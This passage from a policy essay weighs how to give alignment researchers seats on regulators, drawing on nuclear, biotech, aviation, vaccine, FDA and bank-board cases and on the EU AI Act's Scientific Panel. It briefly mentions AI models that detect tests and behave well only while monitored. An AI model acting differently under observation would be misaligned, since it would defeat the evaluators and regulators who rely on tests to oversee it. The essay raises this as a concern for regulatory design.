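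The new law didn't stop Fermi 1. Trade unions challenged the permit and lost in the Supreme Court in 1961, partly because the commission still had to rule on safety before the reactor could operate. The reactor did go into operation, and in October 1966 a loose metal plate blocked the coolant flow and some of the fuel melted, without serious harm to the public. The committee had asked for more evidence and had not predicted this failure, so the accident doesn't prove it was right. But the commission had approved construction while its own advisers thought the central safety question was open.

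The committee had more success with the much larger reactors that companies proposed in the 1960s. Its members worried that a melted core might break through the containment building, which designers had treated as the last barrier. Their pressure in 1966 led the commission to review the problem and strengthen its requirements for emergency cooling. The committee had no power to order this, but it examined each application and could raise the same concern each time.

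The statute still protects the committee. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had inherited the licensing work, to reduce the committee's role to the legal minimum and focus its reviews on novel or noteworthy issues. If the committee had existed only by the commission's choice, the order could have abolished it.

### Biologists regulating their own field

The closest historical parallel to putting alignment researchers on a regulatory body is probably the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked other researchers to postpone some of these experiments until they understood the dangers better. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, set up the committee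 later that year.

The committee had a charter but no statute of its own, and formally it only advised NIH. In practice, it shaped the safety guidelines that NIH issued in 1976 and made a condition of its grants. The people who wrote the guidelines came from the laboratories that would have to follow them. A university that broke the guidelines could lose its NIH funding, but a private company with no NIH money was free to ignore them.

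NIH's committee began with scientists and soon added a political scientist and an ethicist. In 1978 the health secretary, Joseph Califano, enlarged it to 25 members and reserved places for people who knew about law, public attitudes, the environment and public health. These members remained a minority. The HFEA later had a similar mix of backgrounds but a different balance of power, because its professionals can never form a majority of the full membership.

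The scientists' view of the danger changed within a few years. Experiments failed to confirm their worst fears, and the committee relaxed the rules several times. In 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed Berg's letter, proposed with another biologist that the guidelines become voluntary. In 1982 the committee decided to loosen them again but keep them compulsory. The members from outside science could not have carried that decision alone, so many of the committee's scientists must also have wanted binding rules. Still, a research community's bias can change direction. Berg's group had been more cautious than the government in 1974, but by 1981 some of the same people wanted less regulation than the government's advisers did.

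In 1983, the committee approved a University of California plan to spray plants with bacteria altered to reduce frost damage. A federal judge blocked the trial in 1984 because NIH had not properly assessed its environmental effects, and an appeals court upheld that part of the ruling the next year. The committee was strong in molecular biology, but ecologists knew more about where bacteria might spread outdoors, so adding more molecular biologists would probably not have prevented the inadequate assessment. The trial took place in 1987, after further review, and researchers reported no environmental harm.

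### Boeing's employees as the FAA's experts

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had the opposite problem with the Boeing 737 MAX. It had access to people who knew the aircraft very well, but Boeing employed them. American law has long allowed the FAA to delegate certification work to private individuals and companies. In 2009 the FAA authorised Boeing to select employees who would check designs on the FAA's behalf. By the time of the crashes, a few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees in this programme.

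These employees had the authority to find that a design complied with the rules, but they depended on Boeing for their pay and careers. In a 2016 internal survey, about four in ten respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. The FAA kept its formal power to reject a design, but it first had to learn that something was wrong.

The House transportation committee traced what happened to some of that knowledge in its final report on the 737 MAX, published in September 2020. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the MCAS flight-control software moved the tail at the wrong time. He judged the result catastrophic. Several of the employees acting for the FAA knew about the test but did not report it to the agency. In 2015 another of them asked colleagues whether the failure of a single sensor could cause MCAS to misfire. It could, but Boeing kept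 a design that relied on one sensor at a time. False readings from that sensor set off MCAS in the crashes of October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

An FAA group had to determine what training 737 MAX pilots needed. Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had misled the group about how the plane's MCAS software worked. The group left MCAS out of its report, and airline manuals and training then omitted it too. More expertise within the group might have prompted better questions, but the group would also have needed access to Boeing's test results.

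Congress kept delegation after the crashes. A law passed in December 2020 required the FAA to approve each employee a manufacturer chose for this work, prohibited companies from interfering with those employees, and required fuller disclosure about safety-critical systems. Ending delegation would have required the FAA to hire far more engineers, many of them from the companies it regulated.

### Replacing a whole vaccine committee

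The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) shows how easily a minister can change which experts a government consults. It has advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, since 1964. The health secretary appoints its members. Its charter requires them to have expertise in areas such as immunisation, public health and vaccine research, and reserves one place for someone who can speak to consumers' concerns. By law, most private insurers have to cover vaccines that the committee recommends and the CDC adopts. The committee's votes also determine which vaccines a federal programme buys for children whose families might not be able to afford them.

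In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all seventeen members. He said the committee had persistent conflicts of interest and had become a rubber stamp for vaccines. He named eight replacements two days later, and one withdrew before the first meeting. The other seven met that month and voted five to one, with one abstention, against flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative. Earlier reviews by the CDC and others had found no evidence that the small amounts in vaccines caused harm beyond minor reactions such as redness at the injection site.

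In December the committee, with more new members, voted eight to three to end the recommendation that every newborn receive a hepatitis B vaccine. If the mother had tested negative for the virus, parents would decide with a doctor whether to vaccinate. Most of the evidence on both questions was many years old, so the change in membership explains the new recommendations much better than any new discovery.

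Kennedy's supporters could describe this as democratic control over a panel whose members had too much in common. The dismissed members and the main medical societies saw it as the removal of relevant knowledge. Several of the new members had scientific credentials, but neither view depends on that. The charter described the expertise the committee needed, but Kennedy, who wanted different advice, judged whether candidates had it. When a minister can decide who qualifies, a qualification clause protects expertise only if the minister respects its purpose.

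### How far the comparison with AI holds

An AI regulator would depend on companies for information and people, as the FAA does. Developers employ many alignment researchers, so a ban on financial ties like the DNFSB's would exclude a large part of a small field. The DNFSB could at least look for candidates in universities, the navy's reactor programme and the civilian nuclear industry.

Most of the older formulas also rely on an established profession. Accountants have a licence and British doctors have a register, so an official can check in minutes whether someone qualifies. Alignment research has no licence, register or standard degree, and its members disagree about what the term covers. The DNFSB's wording, "respected experts in the field", is the easiest of the four formulas to copy because it doesn't require a licence, but it does require some agreement about who is respected and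 by whom. The National Academy can draw on decades of nuclear engineering to decide who qualifies, whereas a list of alignment experts would depend much more on which researchers compiled it.

Measurement is another difference, although early measurement in the older fields was limited too. In 1956 the reactor committee had very little operating experience to draw on, and its most useful contribution was to say that the evidence was inadequate. Alignment researchers can already do the same for AI tests. The biologists of the 1970s, however, could test whether weakened laboratory bacteria survived outside the laboratory, and the bacteria did not behave differently when observed. Alignment researchers lack this advantage because some AI models detect tests, so a series of good results is a weaker reason to relax the rules.

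The pace of change affects almost every part of these designs. Ten years passed between Fermi 1's construction permit and its accident, and almost six between Boeing's simulator test and the first 737 MAX crash. Those intervals left time to act on a warning, though in both cases the people in charge let the project continue. AI companies can release several models in a year. A committee that meets every few months might comment on a model after its successor is in use, and the testing methods a member was appointed to understand could fall out of use before the member's five-year term ends.

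Rules meant to keep experts independent also do more harm to a regulator's expertise in a fast-moving field. An accountant who has been out of practice for five years still knows most of what matters about an audit, but an alignment researcher who stopped work in October 2021 would have left before the release of ChatGPT. The PCAOB's cooling-off rule would therefore hurt an AI regulator more than it hurts the PCAOB, though without such a rule the regulator might have to appoint people who only weeks earlier had worked for the companies it oversees.

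## What statistical studies show about experts on boards and in regulators

Cooling-off rules like the PCAOB's are based on the assumption that people who have just left an industry, or who hope to join it, will treat it gently. Researchers have tested that assumption on hundreds of officials and advisers, and have also compared companies with and without experts on their boards. The studies cover securities lawyers, drug advisers, accountants and bankers. Most of them show only correlation, not causation.

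### Officials who leave for industry

Many SEC lawyers leave for firms that defend companies against the SEC. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) describes two ways the prospect of such a job could affect a lawyer's work. She might go easy on defendants to please a future employer. Or, if law firms want people who know how to fight an SEC case, she might prosecute hard to build and advertise her skill.

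deHaan and colleagues traced 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31 per cent later joined private law firms. The researchers compared these lawyers with the rest on the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive. After controlling for the type of case, they found that those who joined law firms had done no worse on any measure and had obtained larger damages in the cases that produced any.

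The difference was clearer for lawyers who joined firms that regularly defended clients against the SEC. Joining a firm with two such cases in the sample, rather than one, was associated with 28 per cent higher damages, a 6.8 per cent increase in the likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 per cent increase in the likelihood of a charge against the chief executive, though the last result was statistically the weakest. There were also some signs of leniency. Among lawyers who left for these firms, those based in Washington, who had easier access to senior officials, had weaker results on some outcomes, as did those who joined firms that already employed many former SEC staff.

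In a smaller set of 195 observations, lawyers who had come to the SEC from private law firms were neither tougher nor softer than their colleagues. Of these results, this one is the most similar to the case of a researcher who leaves an AI company for a regulator, although the lawyers had not worked for the companies they prosecuted.

The study's main weakness is that its sample includes only cases in which the SEC filed charges. The SEC doesn't release data on companies that it investigated but did not charge, so the study can't detect a lawyer who let an investigation lapse as a favour to a future employer. deHaan and colleagues could test for this only indirectly. They looked at cases with heavy press coverage, which lawyers have less freedom to drop, and found no sign that lawyers had been lenient in those cases instead. Talent may also affect the results, because a talented lawyer may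 both win more and get better job offers. deHaan and colleagues controlled for law school and experience, which are rough measures of talent.

*Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) says the research on whether such moves have weakened the SEC is inconclusive. An article on the economics site ProMarket looked at how many SEC enforcement lawyers had connections to the other side of the profession, the firms that sue companies on behalf of shareholders. None of the enforcement lawyers it identified at the SEC in 2015 left to do that work, and only five of those it identified in 2019 had done it before. The article suggests this may be "cultural capture", in which officials absorb the outlook of the people they move among. Research on moves in and out of the agency is poorly suited to detecting this influence, because comparing lawyers who leave with those who stay will show no difference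 if both have the same outlook, however strong its effect.

### Advisers with ties to drug companies

Financial ties are easier to study in drug regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on drugs, and members have to declare their interests, so researchers can match each vote to the voter's ties.

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie, Almeida and colleagues, 2006) examined conflicts of interest at FDA drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. Lenzer's summary, *Conflicts of interest are common at FDA*, reports that at least one member or consultant had a conflict in 73 per cent of the 221 meetings, and that 28 per cent of members and voting consultants had one. Excluding the conflicted voters would have made the margins less favourable to the drugs under review but would not have changed any majority. Managed Healthcare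 Executive (2006) reports that voters with any conflict were 10 per cent more likely to favour the drug, but notes that the voting samples were small and that members may not have declared every tie.

A count of "any conflict" does not distinguish a consultant who works for one company from one who works for six. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) made that distinction, using 15 years of meetings, 1,379 members and almost 16,000 votes. Compared with members without ties, members whose only ties were to the company seeking approval had about 1.5 times the odds of voting for it. For members who had sat on an advisory board for that company and no other, the odds were about five times as high. If a member without ties had a 50 per cent chance of voting in favour, the chance would be 60 per cent for the first group and 83 per cent for the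 second. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no significant bias.

A specialist who works for several companies may not depend on any of them, or her loyalties may cancel out. Pham-Kanter concluded that regulators shouldn't simply count ties, telling Relias Media that "not all ties are alike." But her data can't show how the bias arose. A company may choose advisers who already admire its drug, in which case the tie didn't create their opinion. A rule that removed these members would still make the votes less favourable to the company, but it would exclude people for views they had reached honestly.

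James Cooper and Joseph Golec went further and questioned whether the conflicts do harm at all. They compared votes with objective criteria. According to Policy and Medicine's *Report Finds "Conflicts of Interest" Have No Effect on FDA Advisory Committee* (2015), committees with conflicted members were more likely to make recommendations that matched those criteria. This may be because companies hire the best specialists. But the FDA decides which conflicted experts to admit, and it has the most reason to admit those who are unusually good or hard to replace. The result therefore supports admitting some conflicted experts after scrutiny, but is poor evidence for dropping the scrutiny.

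Members who represent the public can also have ties to industry. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) points out that these representatives may be active in advocacy groups funded by drug companies, and that the FDA has given this less attention than scientists' conflicts. An AI body that reserved seats for affected groups would need to ask those members the same questions about conflicts that it asked its researchers.

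### How often the FDA follows its advisers

An expert's bias matters less if the regulator ignores her advice. Daval and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, found that the FDA usually followed its committees' recommendations between 2010 and 2021. When they disagreed, the FDA was more often the side favouring approval. If it approved a drug after a negative vote, it usually did so without consulting the committee again. It also consulted committees less often over that period.

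*Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* covers 88 meetings and finds that the FDA's action matched the majority vote in 75 of them, or 85 per cent. An agency that allowed every product without reading the advice would have matched 69 per cent, because 61 of the 88 votes favoured keeping or putting a product on the market. FDA staff also see the same trial results as the committee and may reach the same conclusion on their own. The match rate therefore puts a rough upper limit on how often the FDA overrode its advisers, but it is little guide to how often their advice changed the agency's decision.

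About half of the voters at these meetings were temporary members. The FDA's actions matched the majority of temporary members in 87.5 per cent of meetings and the majority of permanent members in 80.7 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. An AI regulator might want one specialist for a model that writes software and another for a model that designs proteins. The results are mildly encouraging for that approach, because they give no sign that a regulator disregards people who join for a single decision. However, the FDA chose the temporary members and may have chosen people it expected to agree with.

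Advisers are also limited because the agency decides when to consult them. Lurie and colleagues note that only 21 per cent of approvals of new drugs in 2001 followed a committee meeting. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of the research, interprets the later decline in consultation as a sign that the FDA strategically chooses when to seek outside advice. Congress gave the reactor committee an advantage by requiring the Atomic Energy Commission to send it every application.

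### Accountants and other financial experts

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 requires a listed company to disclose whether its audit committee, the group of directors that oversees the accounts, includes a financial expert, and to explain why if it doesn't. This is weaker than a reserved seat, since an explanation satisfies the law, but companies responded quickly. The share of S&P 500 companies that identified a financial expert on the board rose from 21 per cent in 2003 to 91 per cent in 2004, and the number of named experts rose from 146 to 832, according to Governance Intelligence's *Corporate directors don their green eyeshades* (2005). Some of these experts were probably existing directors with a new label, but nearly half of those who were new to audit committees were also new to the board.

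The SEC first proposed a narrow definition of "audit committee financial expert" centred on accounting. The definition it adopted in 2003 also covers people who have supervised those who prepare accounts, so a former chief executive with no training in accounting can qualify.

DeFond, Hann and Hu (2005), in *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees of Boards of Directors?*, tested whether investors value accounting expertise differently from other financial expertise. They studied 702 outside directors who joined audit committees before the Act came into force, and measured how each company's share price moved, relative to the market, in the three days around the announcement. Prices rose when the new director was an expert in accounting, but did not react when the director had other financial expertise. The rise was concentrated in companies that were already well governed.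 DeFond and colleagues concluded that expertise helps only when both the expert and the company have characteristics that let the company use it.

*Market reaction to voluntary announcements of audit committee appointments* also found that share prices rose when new committee members had financial expertise. It used 136 announcements from 1990 to 2001, mostly by small companies. The companies chose to announce these appointments, and a company is more likely to publicise a director it expects investors to like. A deeper limitation of both studies is that a price change over a few days measures what investors expect from a director, and investors could be wrong. Agrawal and Chadha (2005) looked at a more direct outcome and found that companies with more financial expertise on their boards had to correct their published accounts less often.

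### Bank directors who understood risk

Even if expertise makes accounts more reliable, it may not make banks safer. *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2008 financial crisis and did worse during it. After the crisis, many people blamed bank directors for not understanding what their banks were doing, which would suggest the opposite pattern.

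Their 2010 draft, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking*, covers between 193 and 322 institutions a year from 2003 to 2008, each with more than $1 billion in assets. They counted a director as an expert if he or she worked in a financial institution, held a finance job in another company, taught a subject such as finance or economics, or invested professionally. On average, experts made up only 22 per cent of independent directors in 2003 and 27 per cent in 2008, and more than a fifth of the banks had none.

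Bank shares in the sample fell by an average of 40 per cent over 2007 and 2008. An increase of one standard deviation in the proportion of experts on the board, a typical difference between banks, was associated with a further fall of about 5 per cent. Once Minton and colleagues took account of property loans and similar exposures, this link disappeared for the sample as a whole but persisted among the larger banks. Larger banks with more experts had also entered the crisis with less capital to absorb losses. In 2006, before the crisis, banks with more experts had higher returns.

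Minton and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that directors have a duty to shareholders, who keep the gains if a gamble succeeds and can lose no more than they invested, while the government protects depositors. A director who understands this may rationally favour more risk. The second is that people familiar with complicated financial products may be more comfortable with them. Neither explanation requires the experts to have been incompetent, since they may have served shareholders well when the public wanted something else.

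The result has some support from outside the United States. Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015), in *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, studied 200 German regional cooperative banks from 2004 to 2009. Banks with more financial expertise on their supervisory boards took more risk and performed no better. The researchers suspect the cause is overconfidence among board members who were entrepreneurs, which differs from both explanations suggested for American banks.

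However, the definition of expertise again matters. Minton and colleagues discuss a study by Fernandes and Fich (2009) that measured directors' average years of banking experience and reached very different results. They attribute this to differences in the banks, the controls and the measure of expertise. Only 12 per cent of the experts in their own sample were commercial bankers, while about a third held finance jobs in companies outside the financial sector. *Banking on the Lawyers* (2023) argues that lawyers on bank boards are good at assessing litigation and regulatory risks, and that directors need to be able to think critically about risk as well as be independent of management.

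### Experts whom companies choose and experts whom the law requires

All the board comparisons are hard to interpret because nobody assigns directors to companies at random. Suppose, for example, that there are 100 bold banks and 100 cautious ones. In a crisis every bold bank loses 50 per cent of its value and every cautious bank loses 30 per cent, whoever is on the board. Bold banks do more complicated business, so 60 of them have appointed a financial expert, against 20 of the cautious banks. The average loss is then 45 per cent at the banks with experts and about 37 per cent at those without. Experts seem to increase a bank's loss by about 8 percentage points, though in this example they have no effect.

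Minton and colleagues controlled for many characteristics, but they acknowledge that an unmeasured appetite for risk could explain their results. If it does, comparing banks with the same appetite for risk would show no difference between those with experts and those without. The researchers looked for evidence that powerful chief executives had picked experts to rubber-stamp risky strategies and did not find it, which rules out one version of the problem. They couldn't exclude the possibility that banks with a large appetite for risk would have done even worse without their experts.

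Changes of personnel that a bank did not choose give better evidence. Many executives of German banks have to retire at a set age. When their replacement raised the proportion of executives with doctorates, the banks took less risk. The banks still chose the replacements, but the result weakens any general claim that knowledgeable people make banks take more risk.

A legal requirement can provide the same kind of test. The one closest to a reserved seat is in the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, which required American banks with more than $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee. Balasubramanyan, Daniel, Haubrich and Naveen (2024) found that the requirement did not reduce bank risk. Among banks that had set up such a committee voluntarily, those whose committees had more risk expertise had fewer impaired assets and better returns for the risk they took.

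One possible explanation is that banks that had to create a committee complied on paper and carried on as before. Another is that their businesses were too simple to need one, so even a diligent committee had little to improve. Either way, a legislator can't assume that a requirement will reproduce the benefits seen where organisations wanted the expertise. This is a serious problem for the argument that a requirement is most useful when the person making appointments would rather avoid experts, because the organisation is also least likely to listen to experts in that situation.

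### What could apply to alignment researchers

The accounting evidence gives fairly strong support for defining expertise narrowly. A clause requiring "AI expertise" would admit someone who had managed data centres, much as the SEC's definition admits a former chief executive. Alignment researchers have no licence, so an alignment clause would have to describe work that a candidate had done. As a simple first step, a law modelled on Sarbanes–Oxley could require an AI regulator or company to name its alignment expert and state that person's qualifications, or explain why it has none.

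Rules on conflicts could distinguish between kinds of tie, an approach the drug evidence supports. A researcher whose only industry income comes from one developer is a poor choice to vote on that developer's model, but could still vote on a competitor's. A researcher with small grants from several developers may be less of a worry than the number of grants suggests. But FDA members voted on one company's product at a time, which made it possible to see which companies each member favoured. A belief that AI is very dangerous, or that the danger is exaggerated, would affect an adviser's votes on every developer's models, so comparing her votes across companies would not reveal it.

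The SEC results are a reason to be wary of banning regulators from later working in industry, particularly if AI companies value former regulators for their skill in testing models. But they offer no evidence about the decision that may matter most, whether to examine a model at all. An AI regulator could fill this gap by recording which staff recommended opening or closing each inquiry, which the SEC's public records don't show.

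The bank studies are the hardest to apply, because they separate expertise from caution, which supporters of reserved seats tend to assume go together. An alignment researcher who is skilled at finding faults in a model is not necessarily cautious about releasing it. On a public regulator she would have no duty to shareholders, so the first of the two explanations for the American banks would not apply to her. The second could, because someone who has spent years studying how models misbehave might become more comfortable with faults that she understands, and her presence might reassure colleagues who would otherwise have asked for a delay. However, many people enter the field because they are worried about AI, which would tend to make them more cautious. A legislature that wants caution would do better to write it into the standard for releasing a model than to rely on the temperament of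 the person in the seat.

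## The European Union's Scientific Panel and AI Office

The EU's AI Act probably comes closer than any other existing law to requiring alignment expertise. It obliges the European Commission, the EU's executive, to keep a panel of independent scientists who help its AI Office supervise general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate the companies that provide these models, order corrections and impose fines, as Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

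Alignment researchers can join the panel, and several have. But the rules do not reserve any places for them, and the panel cannot use any of the Commission's powers itself.

### From Article 68 to the call for experts

Article 68 of the Act requires the Commission to choose panel members who have up-to-date scientific or technical expertise in AI and are independent of AI providers. The panel's jobs include warning the AI Office about systemic risks (large-scale dangers from the most capable models), helping to develop tests, advising on which models should face the strictest duties, and supporting national authorities that ask for help. Members may not take instructions from anyone, and each must publicly declare their interests, according to the text of the article reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

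*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) capped the panel at 60 members and defined the relevant expertise broadly. A member's knowledge can be scientific, technical or "sociotechnical", and it can concern AI, its effects, or anything else that helps to enforce the Act, including fundamental rights and equality.

The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) asked each candidate to show expertise in at least one of eight areas: evaluating models, assessing risk, technical safeguards, misuse and deployment, cyberattacks, AI companies' own security, "emergent systemic risks", and measuring computing power. Candidates also needed a PhD or equivalent experience and a proven scientific impact.

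Alignment fits most clearly under emergent systemic risks. The call's examples there include misalignment, deceptive behaviour and loss of control (when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system). An alignment researcher could also qualify under evaluation, because it covers what models tend to do as well as what they can do.

However, the clause requires expertise in only "at least one" of the eight areas, so an expert in digital watermarks, or in measuring the computing power used in training, would also qualify. The Commission had to consider the need for a mix of disciplines, but there was no minimum for any area, so it could lawfully have appointed 60 people who had never studied misalignment.

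The Regulation does reserve seats on the panel by nationality. At least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of the EU's 27 member states or of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which belong to both the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) and the European Economic Area. Each of these 30 countries gets between one and three members.

### The argument over national quotas

While the Commission was choosing the members, Zenner (2025) objected to the quotas in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*. He works for a member of the European Parliament but was giving his own view. He wrote that member states, whose approval the Commission needed for the Regulation, had pressed for a guaranteed place each. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would all have someone ready to deal with the most advanced models. He said earlier EU expert groups had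 consisted of AI generalists, with mixed results. He wanted specialists who had tested models while working outside the leading companies, including people in their twenties and thirties.

Zenner also pointed out that a country is guaranteed one seat only if a suitable person from there applies and the Commission can still cover the relevant areas of expertise. He urged the Commission to use this exception.

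The first argument for quotas is that the Act requires fair geographical representation. The panel also serves national authorities, and a member who knows a country's language and regulators may be more useful to that country's authorities. Without quotas, experts from a few large countries with famous universities might take most of the places. Governments may also find it easier to accept an unwelcome finding from a panel that includes one of their nationals, though nobody has tested this.

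The European Commission's list of members suggests that the panel lost less expertise to the quotas than Zenner feared. It names 49 people from the quota countries and 11 from elsewhere, one short of the maximum of 12. Every EU member state, Norway and Iceland have at least one member, but Liechtenstein has none. Sixteen countries have exactly one, so the guarantee determined at most 16 of the 60 places, and probably fewer, since some of those 16 people would have been strong candidates anyway.

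The rule is also based on members' nationality rather than where they work. Ireland's only member is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor whom the members nominated as chair. One of Lithuania's two members is Mantas Mazeika, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Using nationality gave the Commission a much larger pool of candidates than the quotas suggest. It also weakens one argument for quotas, because a Lithuanian who works in America may know little about Lithuania's regulators.

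Nationality is also a poor guide to outlook. According to the University of Cambridge, five panel members hold or have held posts at its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Under the quota rule, they count as Irish, Italian, Spanish, Austrian and Finnish. Another ten members belong to or work with ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning researchers. Colleagues often disagree, but if they do share a bias, differences in nationality will not remove it.

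Panel members serve for 24 months, and the Commission can renew their terms. It can dismiss a member early for breaking the rules on independence or confidentiality, and under the call for experts it can also dismiss one who can no longer contribute effectively. The Commission therefore has less freedom to remove members than the American health secretary had over the vaccine committee. But it could still replace an awkward member within two years, without giving a reason, by not renewing their term.

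### How many members study alignment

A count of alignment researchers on the panel needs a strict rule, because people use "AI safety" for topics as different as watermarks and bioweapons. Here, a member counts only if they have published research on why AI systems fail to pursue what people intend, or on how to detect or correct such failures. Policy work and research on how criminals might use a model don't count. By this rule, at least eight of the 60 members qualify.

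| Member | Nationality | Research that meets the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Alessandro Abate | Italy | How a machine can misjudge a person's goals from that person's behaviour |
| Sahar Abdelnabi | Egypt | How models change their behaviour when they detect a test |
| Yoshua Bengio | Canada | AI systems that would explain and predict without pursuing goals |
| Adam Gleave | United Kingdom | How to compare the reward a system has learned with the intended one |
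| Jacob Hilton | United Kingdom | How results get worse when training pushes too hard on an imperfect reward |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Germany | Whether models deceive people in order to reach a goal |
| Mantas Mazeika | Lithuania | Whether models have consistent preferences, and how to change them |
| Daniel Paleka | Croatia | How to find errors in a model's answers when people can't check them directly |

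Several other members have expertise close to alignment. Maksym Andriushchenko, whose selection the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems announced together with Abdelnabi's, is best known for showing how users can bypass a model's safeguards, which mainly concerns misuse. Hjalmar Wijk led a study at METR that compared AI agents with human research engineers, which measures ability rather than intent. Mazeika's record is mixed, as the Center for AI Safety (CAIS, 2026) highlights his work on both malicious use and machine ethics.

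Eight is a minimum, and the method favours researchers with well-known publications in English. Four of the eight are among the 11 members from outside the quota countries, and the other four are among the 49 from inside. If the field is concentrated outside Europe, the limit of 12 outsiders restricts alignment expertise more than expertise in, say, European law. That supports Zenner's objection, although a count based on well-known researchers would tend to exaggerate the difference.

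The Commission therefore appointed a fair number of alignment researchers voluntarily, and the same rules would allow the next Commission that chooses a panel to appoint none.

### Testers who work with AI companies

Zenner considered outside testers essential, but their work usually depends on cooperation from the companies whose models they test. He thought panel members could have research grants and testing contracts if enough other members had no such ties and the panel was impartial as a group.

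LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025) reports that the Commission relaxed its conflict-of-interest rule for experts, from requiring no conflicts in the October 2024 draft to requiring only independence from AI providers in the final version. The Regulation bars members from having a job or contract with a provider that could affect their independence. The call for experts was stricter and ruled out anyone with a job or contract at a provider, whether or not it would affect their judgement.

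Both rules refer to the expert's own contracts, and neither text deals directly with an expert whose employer has the contract, as can happen at METR or at Apollo Research, which Hobbhahn co-founded. On a plain reading, a researcher at a testing organisation could therefore join the panel while her employer worked with OpenAI.

The declaration form that came with the call covers more than the ban. Candidates declare jobs, consultancy and unpaid posts from the previous five years, and current investments. They also declare whether they, or "the research entity to which [they] belong", received support from any organisation with an interest in the panel's field. Support includes grants and non-financial help, so candidates should arguably declare free access to an unreleased model. Non-profits count too, so candidates should declare a grant from a foundation worried about AI catastrophe just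 as they would one from a developer.

Candidates have to name each organisation and give dates. That would let a reader distinguish a tester who works with one company from one who works with five, the distinction that mattered in the study of American drug advisers. But the questions about jobs and research support do not require candidates to state amounts, so a small travel grant and a large research budget could look much the same.

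When a panel member declares a tie to a company, the consequences depend on the task. The panel's secretariat, which the AI Office and the Commission's research centre run jointly, has to identify and manage conflicts of interest, and the Commission considers them when it assigns work. The Commission could keep a member off work on one company's models and still assign her to another's. The Regulation doesn't specify whether she could vote on an alert about the company she works with, and leaves the details of voting to the panel's rules of procedure.

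### What happens to a qualified alert

The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning that lets the Commission investigate a model. Several members might seek one if, for example, they suspected that a new model behaves well only while its developer is monitoring it.

Panel members can start drafting an alert without anyone's permission, but they would do this work unpaid because the Commission pays them only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), they would need reason to suspect that a model either poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities those conditions require if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The alert must identify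 the provider and give the facts and reasons behind the suspicion.

A majority of the panel must then support the alert, or 31 votes on a full panel of 60. The eight alignment researchers would have to persuade at least 23 colleagues. This prevents one school of thought from issuing alerts by itself, but a warning about hidden behaviour also depends on whether specialists in law, robotics or biosecurity find the evidence convincing.

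The AI Office has two weeks to deal with a complete alert. If it asks for more information, the alert isn't complete until the panel provides that information. The AI Office then decides whether to demand documents from the provider, evaluate the model, or pursue corrective measures, which can go as far as removing the model from the EU market. If it does none of these, it closes the alert. Before it acts, it must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states. The secretariat appoints three panel members to advise on the measures.

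The alert is therefore weaker than a right to open an investigation. The AI Office must make a decision in response, but it can decide to do nothing, and the Regulation does not require it to give reasons for closing an alert. The panel must publish its opinions and recommendations, apart from confidential material, but the publication rule does not mention alerts. Unlike the American reactor committee's reports, alerts are not guaranteed to be made public.

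The wording of the first ground may also exclude some of the warnings that alignment researchers are best placed to give. A warning that a company's tests cannot show whether its model is dangerous could be more accurate than a warning that the model is dangerous, but it is harder to present as a concrete risk. For the largest models, members could try the second ground instead, which depends on what a model can do. That would help if the Commission had not yet classified the model as a systemic risk, because classification would oblige the provider to assess and reduce the risks. Most leading models already exceed the computing threshold, so an alert on this ground might add little for them.

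### Asking for a company's documents

Evidence for an alert about hidden behaviour would probably be in the developer's own records. The panel cannot demand these records itself, but it can ask the Commission to do so, through a procedure that has more steps than issuing an alert.

The request for documents must come from a rapporteur, the member who leads one of the panel's tasks, and at least a third of the panel (20 people when it is full) must authorise it. The rapporteur must show that she cannot complete the task without the documents and that she is asking for no more than she needs. Alignment expertise is useful because she has to specify the type and amount of material before she has seen any of it. Someone who has trained models would know to ask for the records of what a monitor flagged during training. A rapporteur without that experience might ask for "all relevant safety information"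 and receive only promotional material.

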